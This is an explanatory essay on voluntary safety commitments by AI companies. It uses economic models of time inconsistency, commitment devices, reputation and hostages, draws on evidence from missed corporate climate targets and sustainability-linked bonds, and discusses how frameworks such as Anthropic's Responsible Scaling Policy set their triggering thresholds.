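# Self-binding by AI companies: when voluntary safety commitments make costly precautions happen

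## Why a company would bind itself, and what AI companies have promised

Self-binding means deliberately limiting one's own later choices to guard against temptation. In AI governance, this is usually a public promise by a company that develops the most capable AI models. The company commits to taking a specified precaution, such as holding a model back or tightening security, once the model reaches a specified level of danger, even if this means spending money, moving more slowly or losing market position. Most such promises appear in a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published one in September 2023, and other large developers followed. They did so voluntarily, though a few governments have since begun to require frameworks by law.

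A company can make a safety promise sincerely and still find it hard to keep. In a hypothetical case, a company promises not to release any model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon until it has filters that reliably block such requests. Eighteen months later, it has built such a model, but its testers still sometimes get past the filters, and its engineers want ten more weeks to improve them. A rival plans to launch a comparable model in three weeks. Customers are waiting, investors have seen the revenue forecast, and the rival's model will reach the market whatever the company does.

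Real companies have promised much the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's capabilities outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures as perhaps the most notable part of its new policy. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model past the danger threshold once it had put the required safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment.

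### Time inconsistency and commitment devices

Economists call the problem in that meeting time inconsistency, which means that the plan a planner thought best at the start is no longer the one they prefer when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. Society would do best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, the government does best to pay for dams and levees. Even if the government announces that it won't build dams, people expect it to protect the houses once families have moved in, so they build there and the government then builds the dams. Patents have the same structure. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage inventions, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to withhold the protection.

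The general argument needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in each period, x₁ and x₂ what people do in response, and S the outcome that everyone wants as high as possible. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on the π₂ they expect. Write X₁ and X₂ for the functions that give people's responses. A planner who chooses both policies at the start sets π₂ so that:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

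The last term is the effect of the expected second-period policy on first-period behaviour. A planner who chooses afresh in the second period drops that term, because x₁ has already happened. Choosing afresh each time therefore gives a worse result overall, even though each choice is the best available at the time. The planner's goal S never changes, and Kydland and Prescott said explicitly that the planner need not be stupid, evil or short-sighted.

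If nobody's earlier actions depend on what they expect π₂ to be, the last term is zero and the problem disappears. So this argument for self-binding applies to an AI company only if someone behaves differently beforehand because they expect the delay.

Made-up numbers help here. Say the promise, if people believe it, brings the company benefits worth 10 (staff who join, customers who trust it), and the delay costs 8. Promising and then delaying leaves the company 2 ahead. But the benefits arrive first. When the delay falls due, the company compares a loss of 8 with the price of breaking, meaning everything it expects to lose by not keeping the promise. If that price is 5, it launches. Staff and customers can do this sum in advance, and if they do they withhold the 10. Raise the price of breaking to 9 and the company delays, never pays the 9, and comes out 2 ahead. Its promise is now credible: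 others have reason to expect the company to keep it, because keeping it will be the company's best choice when the time comes. (The sum leaves out the harm that the delay might prevent. A company that cares about that harm would add it to the case for keeping the promise.)

An arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise, or makes breaking it impossible, is a commitment device. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), using the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little, since the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. The buyer gains from limiting his options because the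 seller can see that he would no longer pay more than $16,000.

Schelling also described three ways such devices can fail. The seller can find the third party and pay for the buyer's release. A pledge of reputation works only if both the original position and the final outcome become public. A party who wants to give way will try to reinterpret the original commitment so that giving way does not count as a breach. All three problems have counterparts for AI companies, especially the second, because outsiders can see whether a model has launched but usually depend on the company to learn how well a safeguard works.

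He also noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. This right lets a corporation borrow or sign a contract, because the other side knows it has a legal remedy. A policy that a company merely posts on its website offers no obvious equivalent. If no law backs the policy, most of its force has to come from the company's reputation.

### Why an organisation is harder to bind than a person

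The standard example of self-binding is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks. Philosophers and lawyers long extended the idea to whole societies, which they described as binding themselves through constitutions. The political theorist Jon Elster did the same in 1979 but later changed his mind. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, his second book on the subject, Elster (2000) credited the change to his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that nobody in politics tries to bind himself, only other people. Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and pointed out that Ulysses also constrained others by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

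A company is in the same position as a polity here. The executives who sign a safety policy may have left by the time it constrains a decision, and the people who want to launch may never have agreed to it. Members of an organisation can outvote or replace one another, and they can also reinterpret the policy. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the tests of autonomous capability named in its policy with others it thought were stronger. It did so without amending the policy, although the ambiguous wording could be read as requiring an amendment. The stakes were small, but the company decided what its own promise had meant. In February 2026 it went further and rewrote the whole policy.

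A company can abandon a plan even when its goal hasn't changed, as Kydland and Prescott's planner does. It can also acquire managers with different goals, which is closer to the temptation Ulysses feared.

Constitutional theorists commonly raise two objections to collective self-binding, the "non-bindingness problem" (roughly, that whoever makes a commitment can also undo it) and the "binding-others problem". *Ulysses Rebound*, a study of constitutional precommitment, argues that both rest on a confusion, since whether someone is committed often lies outside that person's control. This reply has some merit for companies. How tightly a safety promise holds depends a good deal on how employees, customers and courts respond to a breach, whatever the chief executive wants. An organisation can also divide authority, which a lone person cannot do. In one of Schelling's house-buying examples, the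 buyer is an agent who can hold firm at $16,000 because his board has authorised only that amount and cannot meet again for months.

### The audiences of a promise

Since the argument depends on people acting differently beforehand, it matters who they are and what they would do.

A promise first affects the company's own later managers. If they expect it to hold, they must fund the safeguard early, because an unfinished safeguard will block a launch. Putting off unpleasant work is one of the temptations that Elster lists, and a public deadline works against it. Anthropic (2026) said its original policy was meant partly as an internal "forcing function", a public target that makes a company organise and fund work it would otherwise put off. There is some evidence that it had this effect. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky quoted Anthropic's statement that its security,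 red-teaming and other teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. This is the company's own account, but hiring costs money, and the company had to spend it before facing any launch delay.

People may join or stay at the company because they believe its promise, and they can cite the text when a deadline slips. If staff don't believe the promise, they will treat the safety team's requests as negotiable.

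Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which other developers would see its policy and adopt similar ones. But a rival who is sure that a competitor will stop at a threshold can also speed up and take the market. A believed commitment can therefore help the other side, unlike in Schelling's house sale, where it always helps the person who makes it.

Regulators might use a company's policy as a draft for rules that cover every company, or they might decide that rules are unnecessary. The second possibility worried some readers of *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals. They feared that people would see voluntary policies as a good substitute for regulation. A month later, METR edited the page to say that it had not meant to suggest this.

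If investors believe the promise, they will account for a possible delay when they value the company and will have less reason to complain if one happens. Some may invest elsewhere. A company that needs capital therefore has a motive to word its policy vaguely, so that investors read it as flexible while staff and regulators read it as firm.

### Promises, forecasts, goals and descriptions

Frontier safety frameworks mix several kinds of statements, often on the same page. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what has gone wrong if what each one describes does not happen.

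Only a promise gives an outsider grounds to say that an AI company did something it had undertaken not to do. If a forecast such as "We expect models with this capability in two years" fails, the company was mistaken. A company can also miss a goal without breaking its word. Anthropic's 2026 safety roadmap, for example, consists of public goals that the company will grade itself on, and Anthropic states that they are not hard commitments. Descriptions of plans can go out of date, and Anthropic called its October 2024 outline of planned safeguards "non-binding descriptions" of its plans.

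Some statements fall in between. Under Google DeepMind's first framework, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols". "Additional protocols" could mean many things, so a reader could reasonably call this a promise to do something unspecified.

### The if-then commitment

Most companies settled on the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model can do X, precaution Y will be in place, and that the company will delay if it is not. In an example from Karnofsky's paper, X, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He suggests that the person probably has a college education,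 perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and that a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent.

The Y has two parts. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model so that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the trained model's numerical parameters), because anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse. If the developer cannot do both, it should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear.

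Karnofsky thought the form had political advantages. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can support it because they expect real safeguards to follow, and people who expect them late or never can support it because they expect it to require little beyond testing. This probably helps explain how fast the idea spread. In mid-2024 Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to the tripwire, so the companies that had signed by then were promising burdensome safeguards that they did not yet have to adopt. Time inconsistency predicts that companies will resist little at that stage and much more later.

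### How the form spread, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. It spelled out the early levels but left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined. METR, which had been consulting with several parties on the idea, published its general proposal a week later. METR said a good policy should name the dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed to contain them, and the tests that would give early warning. It should commit the developer to pause if protections fall behind. It should also let outsiders check compliance and prevent the company from changing the policy hastily or in secret. METR's proposal allowed an escape clause in case rivals did not pause.

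By mid-2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own frameworks, and the three companies differed in how much they committed to in advance. OpenAI graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. It committed to deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and to continue developing only those that scored high or below. Anthropic matched each capability level to a set of safeguards and committed to pause as needed. Google DeepMind listed "critical capability levels" and possible safeguards but did not yet specify which safeguards went with which level, so the company would decide case by case.

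Sixteen companies then made a joint commitment, in connection with the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, to set up frameworks in time for the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the text that Karnofsky reproduces, each company is to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them, and describe how it will keep risks below them. The companies also commit not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. As written, this is as strong as anything in the individual policies, but each company sets its own threshold, so the strength of the promise depends on a number or description that the company had yet to write.

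The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. An update can loosen a promise as easily as tighten it. The count shows that publishing a framework had become normal among leading developers, but not how many of those frameworks contain a promise that would hold in the meeting described at the start. The report also found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

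### Two ways that tied hands can turn out

If a promise holds, management may take a costly precaution that it would otherwise have skipped, which is the purpose of making the promise. Anthropic says its policy led it to build increasingly accurate classifiers to meet its ASL-3 standard. These programs screen users' questions and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

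A promise may also hold management to the wrong act and keep it from a better one. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer on Kydland and Prescott, illustrates this problem with a river that seldom floods but sweeps away homes, where a strict rule against bailouts leaves the victims without help. AI companies have faced a milder version. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval for testing its models. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late and reported that the extra time had produced better tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed work. The explanation is plausible, since a hurried test can miss what a model is able to do, but a company that had missed a deadline and wanted a looser one could be expected to give the same explanation. Karnofsky had warned in general terms that many of the tests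 and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning.

The two outcomes are hard to tell apart from outside when it matters. At the company with the unfinished filters, a manager might argue that the filters were the wrong safeguard all along, and that identity checks on customers, which are ready today, would protect the public better. The manager may be right, because much can change in this field in eighteen months, but a manager who simply wanted to beat the rival to market would make the same argument. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares Elster's title, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew can know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, the later Ulysses is plainly bewitched, but an AI company's later managers may be under pressure from a rival and also know more than the people who wrote the promise. The case for binding them therefore depends on how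 often they want to be released because of the pressure rather than the knowledge, and on how much harm the promised act would do if it turned out to be the wrong one.

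## Working out whether a promise will be kept

When the manager wants to launch before the filters are ready, the company has three choices. It can wait, as it promised. It can launch anyway and hope that nobody notices, or that those who do won't mind much. Or it can publish a new version of its policy that no longer requires the filters, and then launch without breaking any promise. A company that looks only at its own gain will pick whichever option leaves it best off.

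### The keep-or-break condition

Let D be the cost of the precaution, which in this case is mostly revenue and market share lost to the delay. Let p be the chance that outsiders notice a breach, F the fine if they do, and R the value of the trust the company then loses. Let A be the cost of openly rewriting the promise: bad press, some resignations, a more sceptical regulator. Breaking the promise costs p(F + R) on average, so the company keeps it only when

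D < p(F + R) and D < A.

In an invented example, D is $400m, F is $1m and R is $500m. If the chance of being noticed is 0.5, breaking the promise costs $250.5m on average, so the company breaks it to save $400m. At 0.9, breaking it costs $450.9m, so the company waits. Waiting becomes cheaper once p reaches just under 0.8. The fine hardly matters, because removing it would lower the average cost of breaking the promise by less than $1m.

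Now suppose that rewriting the policy costs only $100m. Even at p = 0.9, the company rewrites it and launches, and ends up $300m better off than if it had waited. Raising R to $5bn would change nothing, because the company loses that trust only if it breaches the policy, and it can avoid a breach by rewriting the policy for less than it gains from launching.

Most real promises leave the company other ways out. The text may contain an escape clause, or the company may reinterpret a word, as Anthropic did with its tests in 2024. It can also take the precaution in name only, for example with a filter that doesn't work well. Each option has its own downside for the company, which compares D with the smallest of these downsides.

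How much rewriting a promise hurts a company also depends on timing. A company can often see a year ahead that it will reach a threshold requiring expensive precautions. A revision made then looks routine, but the same revision in the week of a launch looks like evasion. The relevant A is therefore the lowest value available at any time before the threshold arrives. Outsiders are also more likely to notice a broken promise to delay than a safeguard that falls short of the promised quality.

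Most executives consider more than the company's gain. If they value preventing the harm at $200m, the net cost of waiting falls to $200m, and they keep the promise even at p = 0.5. Rewriting the promise for $100m would still be cheaper, though executives who cared that much about the harm would presumably count it against rewriting too.

### When binding is worth it

Whether the company ought to wait is a separate question. Suppose the $400m precaution prevents harm worth $900m if the model is dangerous and $100m if it is not, and the chance of a dangerous model is 0.3. These values count harm to everyone. Most of it falls on people outside the company, so the company would skip the precaution if it considered only its own gain.

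A promise to take the precaution with every model would do more harm than good, because the precaution costs $400m and its average benefit is $340m. A threshold can do better, because the company then takes the precaution only when a test comes back positive. The table compares a good test, which catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others, with a weak test, which catches 50% and raises a false alarm on 30%. Amounts in the table are net of the $400m cost.

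| Policy | From dangerous models | From other models | Average per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always act | 0.3 × $500m = $150m | 0.7 × −$300m = −$210m | −$60m |
| Never act | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Act on the good test | 0.3 × 0.8 × $500m = $120m | 0.7 × 0.1 × −$300m = −$21m | $99m |
| Act on the weak test | 0.3 × 0.5 × $500m = $75m | 0.7 × 0.3 × −$300m = −$63m | $12m |

With these payoffs, a threshold beats doing nothing only if the detection rate is more than 1.4 times the false-alarm rate. A test that caught 40% of dangerous models and had a 30% false-alarm rate would lose $3m on average. A perfect test would gain $150m, so the good test gains about two-thirds as much.

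This result depends heavily on the $900m figure. Once the harm prevented in the dangerous case exceeds about $3.55bn, always taking the precaution is better than relying on even the good test, because the dangerous models that the test misses cost more than the unnecessary delays it avoids. Someone who accepts the 0.3 but expects an AI disaster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars should therefore want the precaution every time. Some of the disagreement over if-then commitments probably comes from different estimates of this harm.

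The gains in the table also depend on the company keeping its word. If it can rewrite the policy for $100m whenever the test comes back positive, there is no $99m gain.

### Commitment against flexibility

A threshold is a fairly crude way to fit a promise to circumstances. Economists have studied how to do this in more detail, mostly for central banks. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, gives the example of a central bank told to keep inflation at two percent. Almost everyone would want it to depart from the target in a war or a bank run, but not because the government faces an election. No one can list all the good reasons in advance, though, and a general permission to deviate for good reasons would cover the election too.

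In a 1992 model of monetary policy, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keeps the power to dismiss or override that person, though using this power would do the government political harm. In ordinary times, an override isn't worth that harm. In an extreme crisis it would be, so the central banker, who can see this coming, changes policy just enough to prevent one. Policy still adapts to the crisis, and the government never uses its power. An AI company's safety committee might behave the same way if the chief executive could overrule it but would be harmed by doing so. An outsider would find no cases of the chief executive overruling the committee, and could easily mistake this for independence.

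Getting out of the promise should cost the company as much as the precaution is worth on average, given the test result. In the worked example, a positive result on the good test raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 30% to about 77%, and the precaution is then worth about $719m on average. If getting out cost that much, the company would wait whenever waiting cost less than $719m and launch whenever it cost more, as would someone weighing everybody's interests. After a positive result on the weak test, the chance of danger is only about 42%, and the right price falls to roughly $433m. Getting out should therefore cost less for a company with poor tests. The company in the first example could get out for between $100m and $450.9m, which is too little if its tests are good.

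Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, agreed that a well-designed escape clause could improve on a rigid rule, but doubted that governments could make one work. He modelled a government that fixes its exchange rate and faces a political penalty if it devalues. When workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which destroy jobs while the rate stays fixed. Eventually the government would rather devalue and accept the penalty than lose more jobs. The same penalty might have been enough to stop it from devaluing if workers had expected the rate to hold. Some of the resulting outcomes are far worse than a permanently fixed rate.

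An AI company's promise has a similar weakness, because R depends on what people already believe. The same company with the same policy could therefore keep its promise or break it. If staff and customers trust the promise, the company has $500m of trust to lose, and at p = 0.9 it waits. If they already expect a breach, it may have only $100m to lose. Breaking the promise then costs $90.9m, so the company launches, as they expected.

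Obstfeld also found that the penalty has to fall on the person who decides. His example is cutting the policymaker's salary and returning the money to the government budget, which hurts the policymaker without costing society anything. A fine that shareholders pay does much less to restrain an executive whose bonus depends on the launch.

Sometimes nobody can set a price for leaving, and all a planner can do is take options away. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied a saver in this position, who decides today which choices to leave open to a later self. The later self will learn how much it needs to spend, but will also undervalue the future. In advance, the saver wants to maximise

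θU(c) + W(k),

where c is early spending, k is what remains for later, U and W give the satisfaction from each, and θ is the strength of the need. When the time comes, the later self maximises θU(c) + βW(k) instead, with β below 1. The lower β is, the stronger the temptation.

Only the later self observes θ, the level of need. If an outsider could verify it, the saver could write a contract that allowed the right spending for each level of need, and the trade-off would disappear. Since no outsider can, the best arrangement includes a minimum level of saving. Under a condition on how needs are distributed, this minimum is the only restriction. Stronger temptation calls for a higher minimum. People who report the most extreme needs are all allowed to spend the same amount, because spending any more would be too much however great the need really was.

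For an AI company, c would be the gain from launching, k safety, and θ how urgent the launch really is. The result then supports a short list of safeguards that every model must have before it ships, however urgent the managers say the launch is, with the company free to choose anything stricter. It also suggests that outside testers are useful for more than catching cheats, because a promise can safely contain more exceptions when they can verify more of the situation.

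*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) later corrected two of these results. It showed that the best contract can include "money burning", a deliberate waste of resources, even for the people with the greatest need. A safety policy built this way would let the company depart from its promise only by wasting resources, which is closer to Lohmann's costly override than to an absolute minimum.

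### Reputation as a repeated game

So far R has been a number out of the air. Game theorists derive it from repetition. Suppose that being trusted earns the company b a year, that a breach ends this income for good, and that the company values a dollar next year at δ dollars today. Then

R = bδ + bδ² + bδ³ + … = bδ/(1 − δ).

If b is $100m, R is $900m when δ is 0.9, $400m when it is 0.8 and $100m when it is 0.5. With a 90% chance of being noticed, the company in the example waits when δ is 0.9 and launches when it is 0.8 or 0.5.

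Even a patient company can have a low δ if it doubts that the present situation will last. Suppose its δ would otherwise be 0.9, but it sees a 20% chance each year that a rival will destroy its business or that AI will change the industry beyond recognition. It should then use a δ of 0.72, and R drops from $900m to about $257m. Executives who believe the next two years will decide everything have little reason to protect their company's reputation for the ten years after that.

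*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025), a paper on agents that can choose to forget, cites the standard finding that reputation requires accurate monitoring as well as patience. Vague promises make monitoring hard even when every fact is public. Lohmann compares a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes to a priest in front of their relatives. After the dinner, the man and woman can disagree about whether either of them promised anything. A policy that calls for "appropriate" safeguards leaves similar room for disagreement about what the company promised.

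Forgiveness weakens the penalty too. If trust returns after two years, then at δ = 0.9 the company loses $171m rather than $900m. But some forgiveness is sensible. Lohmann notes that Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a money supply target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. It explained why to an expert audience that accepted the explanations, and its reputation didn't suffer. An audience like that can tell a good excuse from a bad one, so it allows flexibility without making the promise worthless.

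She argues that such audiences are usually weak. Voters can throw a government out, but they can't follow monetary policy closely enough to know when a broken promise was justified. Specialists can, but there are too few of them to do much damage. An AI company's customers are more like the voters, and the researchers who read safety policies line by line are more like the specialists. Employees may be the most useful audience, since they know what is going on and are expensive to replace. But many own shares in the company and would gain from the launch.

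A commenter on the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, disputed the idea that companies can drop voluntary commitments without consequences. The commenter pointed out that a company that had used its safety practices to sell a product could face claims of deceptive advertising, and that a publicly traded company could face claims from shareholders. Large bureaucracies also have trouble dismantling teams and procedures once they exist. These are good reasons to think that R and A are above zero, but they aren't enough to estimate how far above.

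Concern for reputation can fail to keep even a patient, closely watched company to its promise if the gain from a single betrayal outweighs any future punishment. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, calls this a "golden opportunity". If launching first were worth $5bn to the company, the prospect of losing the $900m that trust is worth in the most favourable case above would not deter it. A company that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead of its rivals would have such an opportunity, and that model might also be the one for which the precaution mattered most.

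### Hostages

When reputation is too weak to hold a company to a promise, the company can put up something valuable that it will lose if it breaks the promise. Economists call this a hostage. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, developed the idea for business partners, who often have to make specialised investments they can't reverse and so need some protection against each other.

Raub's main example is an employer who pays to train an employee. The employer gains if the employee stays and loses the money if a competitor hires them away. Knowing this, the employer may not offer the training, which leaves both worse off. The employee can solve the problem by signing a contract to repay part of the cost if they leave early, or less formally by buying a house near the office. In the simplest version of the model, such a hostage works if it is worth more to the employee than the gain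 from leaving. An AI company gains D ($400m) by breaking its promise, so a hostage it was certain to lose if it did so would have to be worth more than $400m.

A hostage can still help when a breach might go unnoticed, because it adds to the other penalties. In the weaker case, where p is 0.5 and rewriting costs $100m, suppose the company deposits $301m as a hostage with an independent trustee and forfeits it if it either breaks or rewrites the promise. Breaking the promise would then cost $401m on average, as would rewriting it, so the company waits. If the terms of the deposit cover only a breach, the company can rewrite the promise for $100m and ask for its deposit back.

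An economics wiki rejects Williamson's argument altogether, on the grounds that handing over a hostage changes nothing because the holder will keep or return it according to what suits them at the time. This objection is fair when the arrangement depends on the holder's goodwill. A regulator or trustee who wanted to stay on good terms with a large AI company might well find a reason to give the money back. Raub's model avoids the problem by assuming that betrayal automatically forfeits the hostage. A real arrangement would need a court or contract that made forfeiture nearly automatic.

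Raub lists other complications. A hostage can be lost through bad luck. For example, the employee in the example above might fall ill, or an AI company might miss a deadline because a supplier failed. Posting a hostage can also cost money in itself. But outsiders may learn something from it that they could not learn otherwise, since a company that secretly expects to break its promise has more reason to refuse. The simple model also implies that people would willingly post hostages of enormous value, which they don't seem to do.

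Spending money on safety early helps in a different way, by lowering D. If the company spends $250m of the $400m on building the filters before the threshold is reached, waiting costs only another $150m. The company then prefers waiting to a breach even at p = 0.5, though it would still save $50m by rewriting the promise.

### What missed climate targets cost

AI companies have made too few promises, for too short a time, to give a good estimate of R. Corporate climate targets offer a larger sample. They are also voluntary and public, and they fall due years after the company was praised for announcing them. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu studied companies with emissions targets due in 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that they followed 1,041 companies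 that had given data to CDP, a nonprofit disclosure platform.

Of these, 88 disclosed that they had missed their target. Another 320 targets "disappeared", meaning that the company stopped reporting progress or moved the goal into the future. That leaves 633 companies, or 61%, that reported success. CarbonCopy's *About 40% firms fail or disappear after announcing emissions reduction targets* gives the same counts for failed and vanished targets. (The sustainability news site Trellis has the figures for success and failure the wrong way round. Columbia's report that about 12% of the companies disclosing an outcome had failed fits only 88.)

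The researchers could check 117 of the vanished targets against emissions data and found that 63% of those companies would have missed them. If that rate held for all 320, about 200 companies missed their targets without saying so, more than twice as many as admitted it. For these companies, the easiest way to deal with a missed target was to stop mentioning it. Finnair, for example, promised in 2017 to cut its emissions intensity to about 17% below its 2013 level by 2020. When 2020 came, it left that target out of its financial statements and included two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

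The companies that did admit failure seldom suffered for it. A search of two business news databases found coverage of only three of the 88. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?* reports that, on average, failure brought no change in media coverage, share price, shareholder resolutions or ratings of environmental and social performance, although announcing a target had improved both coverage and ratings. Only 26 of 78 sustainability reports from companies that had missed their targets acknowledged the failure, and only 16 of those used plain words such as "failed" or "missed".

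FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear were open about missing their targets, and all three attracted negative press. The failures at FedEx and Kraft Heinz made headlines, both companies' shares fell relative to the market, and shareholders later filed environmental proposals. Three cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that R, the penalty once somebody notices, can be real. The low average penalty may have more to do with p, the chance that somebody notices.

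If people notice a breach only through press coverage, p in the condition is 3 in 88, or about 3.4%. With the earlier figures for F and R, the expected cost of breaking the promise is about $17m, and the lost trust would have to be worth more than $11.7bn to make a $400m precaution worthwhile. This somewhat overstates the problem, because investors can read a sustainability report themselves. But if they did, it had no measurable effect on the average share price.

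An earlier share-price test by Jiang, Kim and Lu covered only 90 companies, so it could have missed a modest effect. Their later paper, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), examined 2,417 target announcements from 2006 to 2023. Over the five days around an announcement, share prices fell by an average of 0.235% relative to what market movements would predict, or $235m for a company worth $100bn. They fell further for companies whose disclosures were more credible, such as those that had outsiders check their emissions data, and the companies with larger falls later cut their emissions intensity more. Investors seem to have been fairly good at telling which promises would cost money.

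Jiang and colleagues also asked why companies would keep a promise that investors disliked. One answer is that companies benefited from their targets later, when regulation became more likely. Another is that some companies tied executive pay to environmental and social goals. Among companies whose share price had fallen on the announcement, only those with such pay later made significant cuts in emissions intensity. The study can't show that the pay caused the cuts, since companies that mean to cut emissions may also be the ones that choose such pay. But the finding fits Obstfeld's point that a penalty should reach the person making the decision.

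The climate evidence probably understates the chance that outsiders will notice when an AI company openly retreats from a promise. Journalists and researchers can follow a dozen AI developers and compare each new policy with the last, which they can't do for a thousand emissions targets. AI companies also depend on a small pool of researchers, some of whom care a good deal about safety, so losing trust may hurt them more. But the climate evidence probably overstates the chance that outsiders will notice a breach inside the company. Emissions are measured in tonnes, and the researchers could use old data to catch companies that had gone quiet about their targets. Nobody can yet measure and check the quality of an AI model's safeguards in the same way. Lu proposed that climate targets copy financial reporting, with agreed standards, legal enforcement and independent experts who discuss the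 results. AI companies' safety promises have much less of this than their financial accounts do.

### Bonds that cost more when a target is missed

Some companies have issued sustainability-linked bonds, on which they pay a higher interest rate if they miss a stated climate target. This penalty is close to a hostage in Raub's sense, and it removes much of the doubt about p because the contract specifies the target, the date and the payment.

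The biggest test was the Italian energy company Enel, which issued the first such bond in 2019. Enel missed its 2023 target for direct emissions per unit of electricity generated. According to IPE, a magazine for institutional investors, this raised the interest rate by 0.25 percentage points on ten bonds, which made up about a third of the €29.5bn Enel had raised through such bonds. Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* puts the affected debt at €5.75bn plus $4.75bn. Before the miss, Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work* had reported an estimate of about $27m a year in extra interest on $10.8bn of bonds, which is consistent with a 0.25-point increase.

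The penalty on Enel's loans was even smaller. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Enel had tied several loans to the same target, including a €13.5bn credit facility, with a penalty of only 0.05 percentage points. On that facility, the penalty would have been €6.75m a year if Enel had borrowed the full amount. Greece's Public Power Corporation missed a target in 2022 and faced a larger interest rate increase of half a percentage point on €775m of debt, or about €4m a year (S&P Global, 2023).

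The mechanism worked in that Enel paid the extra interest, but it is unclear whether the threat of paying changed anything. IEEFA, an energy-finance think tank, judged the extra interest too small relative to Enel's finances to encourage it to cut emissions. One investor quoted by IPE worried that such events might even weaken companies' motivation. A firm that has paid a known fee for missing its target may feel that it has settled the matter and doesn't have to explain itself, as it would after breaking a promise.

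Lenders had little reason to mind either. On the day Enel announced the interest increase, one of the affected bonds outperformed a comparable Enel bond with no link to the target, because its holders were about to receive more interest. A penalty paid to the other party compensates them for a breach, which is fair when the breach harms them. But emissions, or a dangerous AI model, mostly harm people who aren't bondholders. A safety bond would make more sense if the money went to someone who had a reason to watch the company closely and didn't want it to fail.

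An AI company could borrow on similar terms, but the penalty would have to be far larger. The interest rate on $10.8bn of debt would have to rise by about 3.7 percentage points, roughly fifteen times Enel's increase, to cost the company $400m in a single year. Investors would also want a target that an auditor could confirm. An auditor could confirm that there was no launch before a set date, but could confirm that filters reliably block a determined user only if the contract also named a test, a pass mark and someone outside the company to run the test.

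## Choosing the threshold that triggers action

A company can set a threshold as a pass mark on a named test, a description of a dangerous ability, or a limit on its overall estimate of risk. It can also act on a forecast of what its next models will do. The choice affects who can tell that the company has crossed the threshold, how easily the company can argue that it hasn't, and how much time it has to prepare.

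### Scores, descriptions, risk estimates and forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone with access to the model and the tasks can repeat the test, so it is hard for a company to dispute the score. The company can still dispute whether the score matters for a particular model, or train the model to score just short of the threshold. A benchmark gives early warning if the company sets the threshold well before the point at which a model becomes dangerous, but scores seldom show where that point is.

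A threshold that describes a capability is closer to what people fear. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to stand in for experts who could design a new biological or chemical weapon. With such a model, a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. Only people with relevant expertise and access to the model can judge whether it has this ability, and they may need months. Meanwhile, the company can argue over every term in the description. The warning usually comes late because testers need a finished or nearly finished model.

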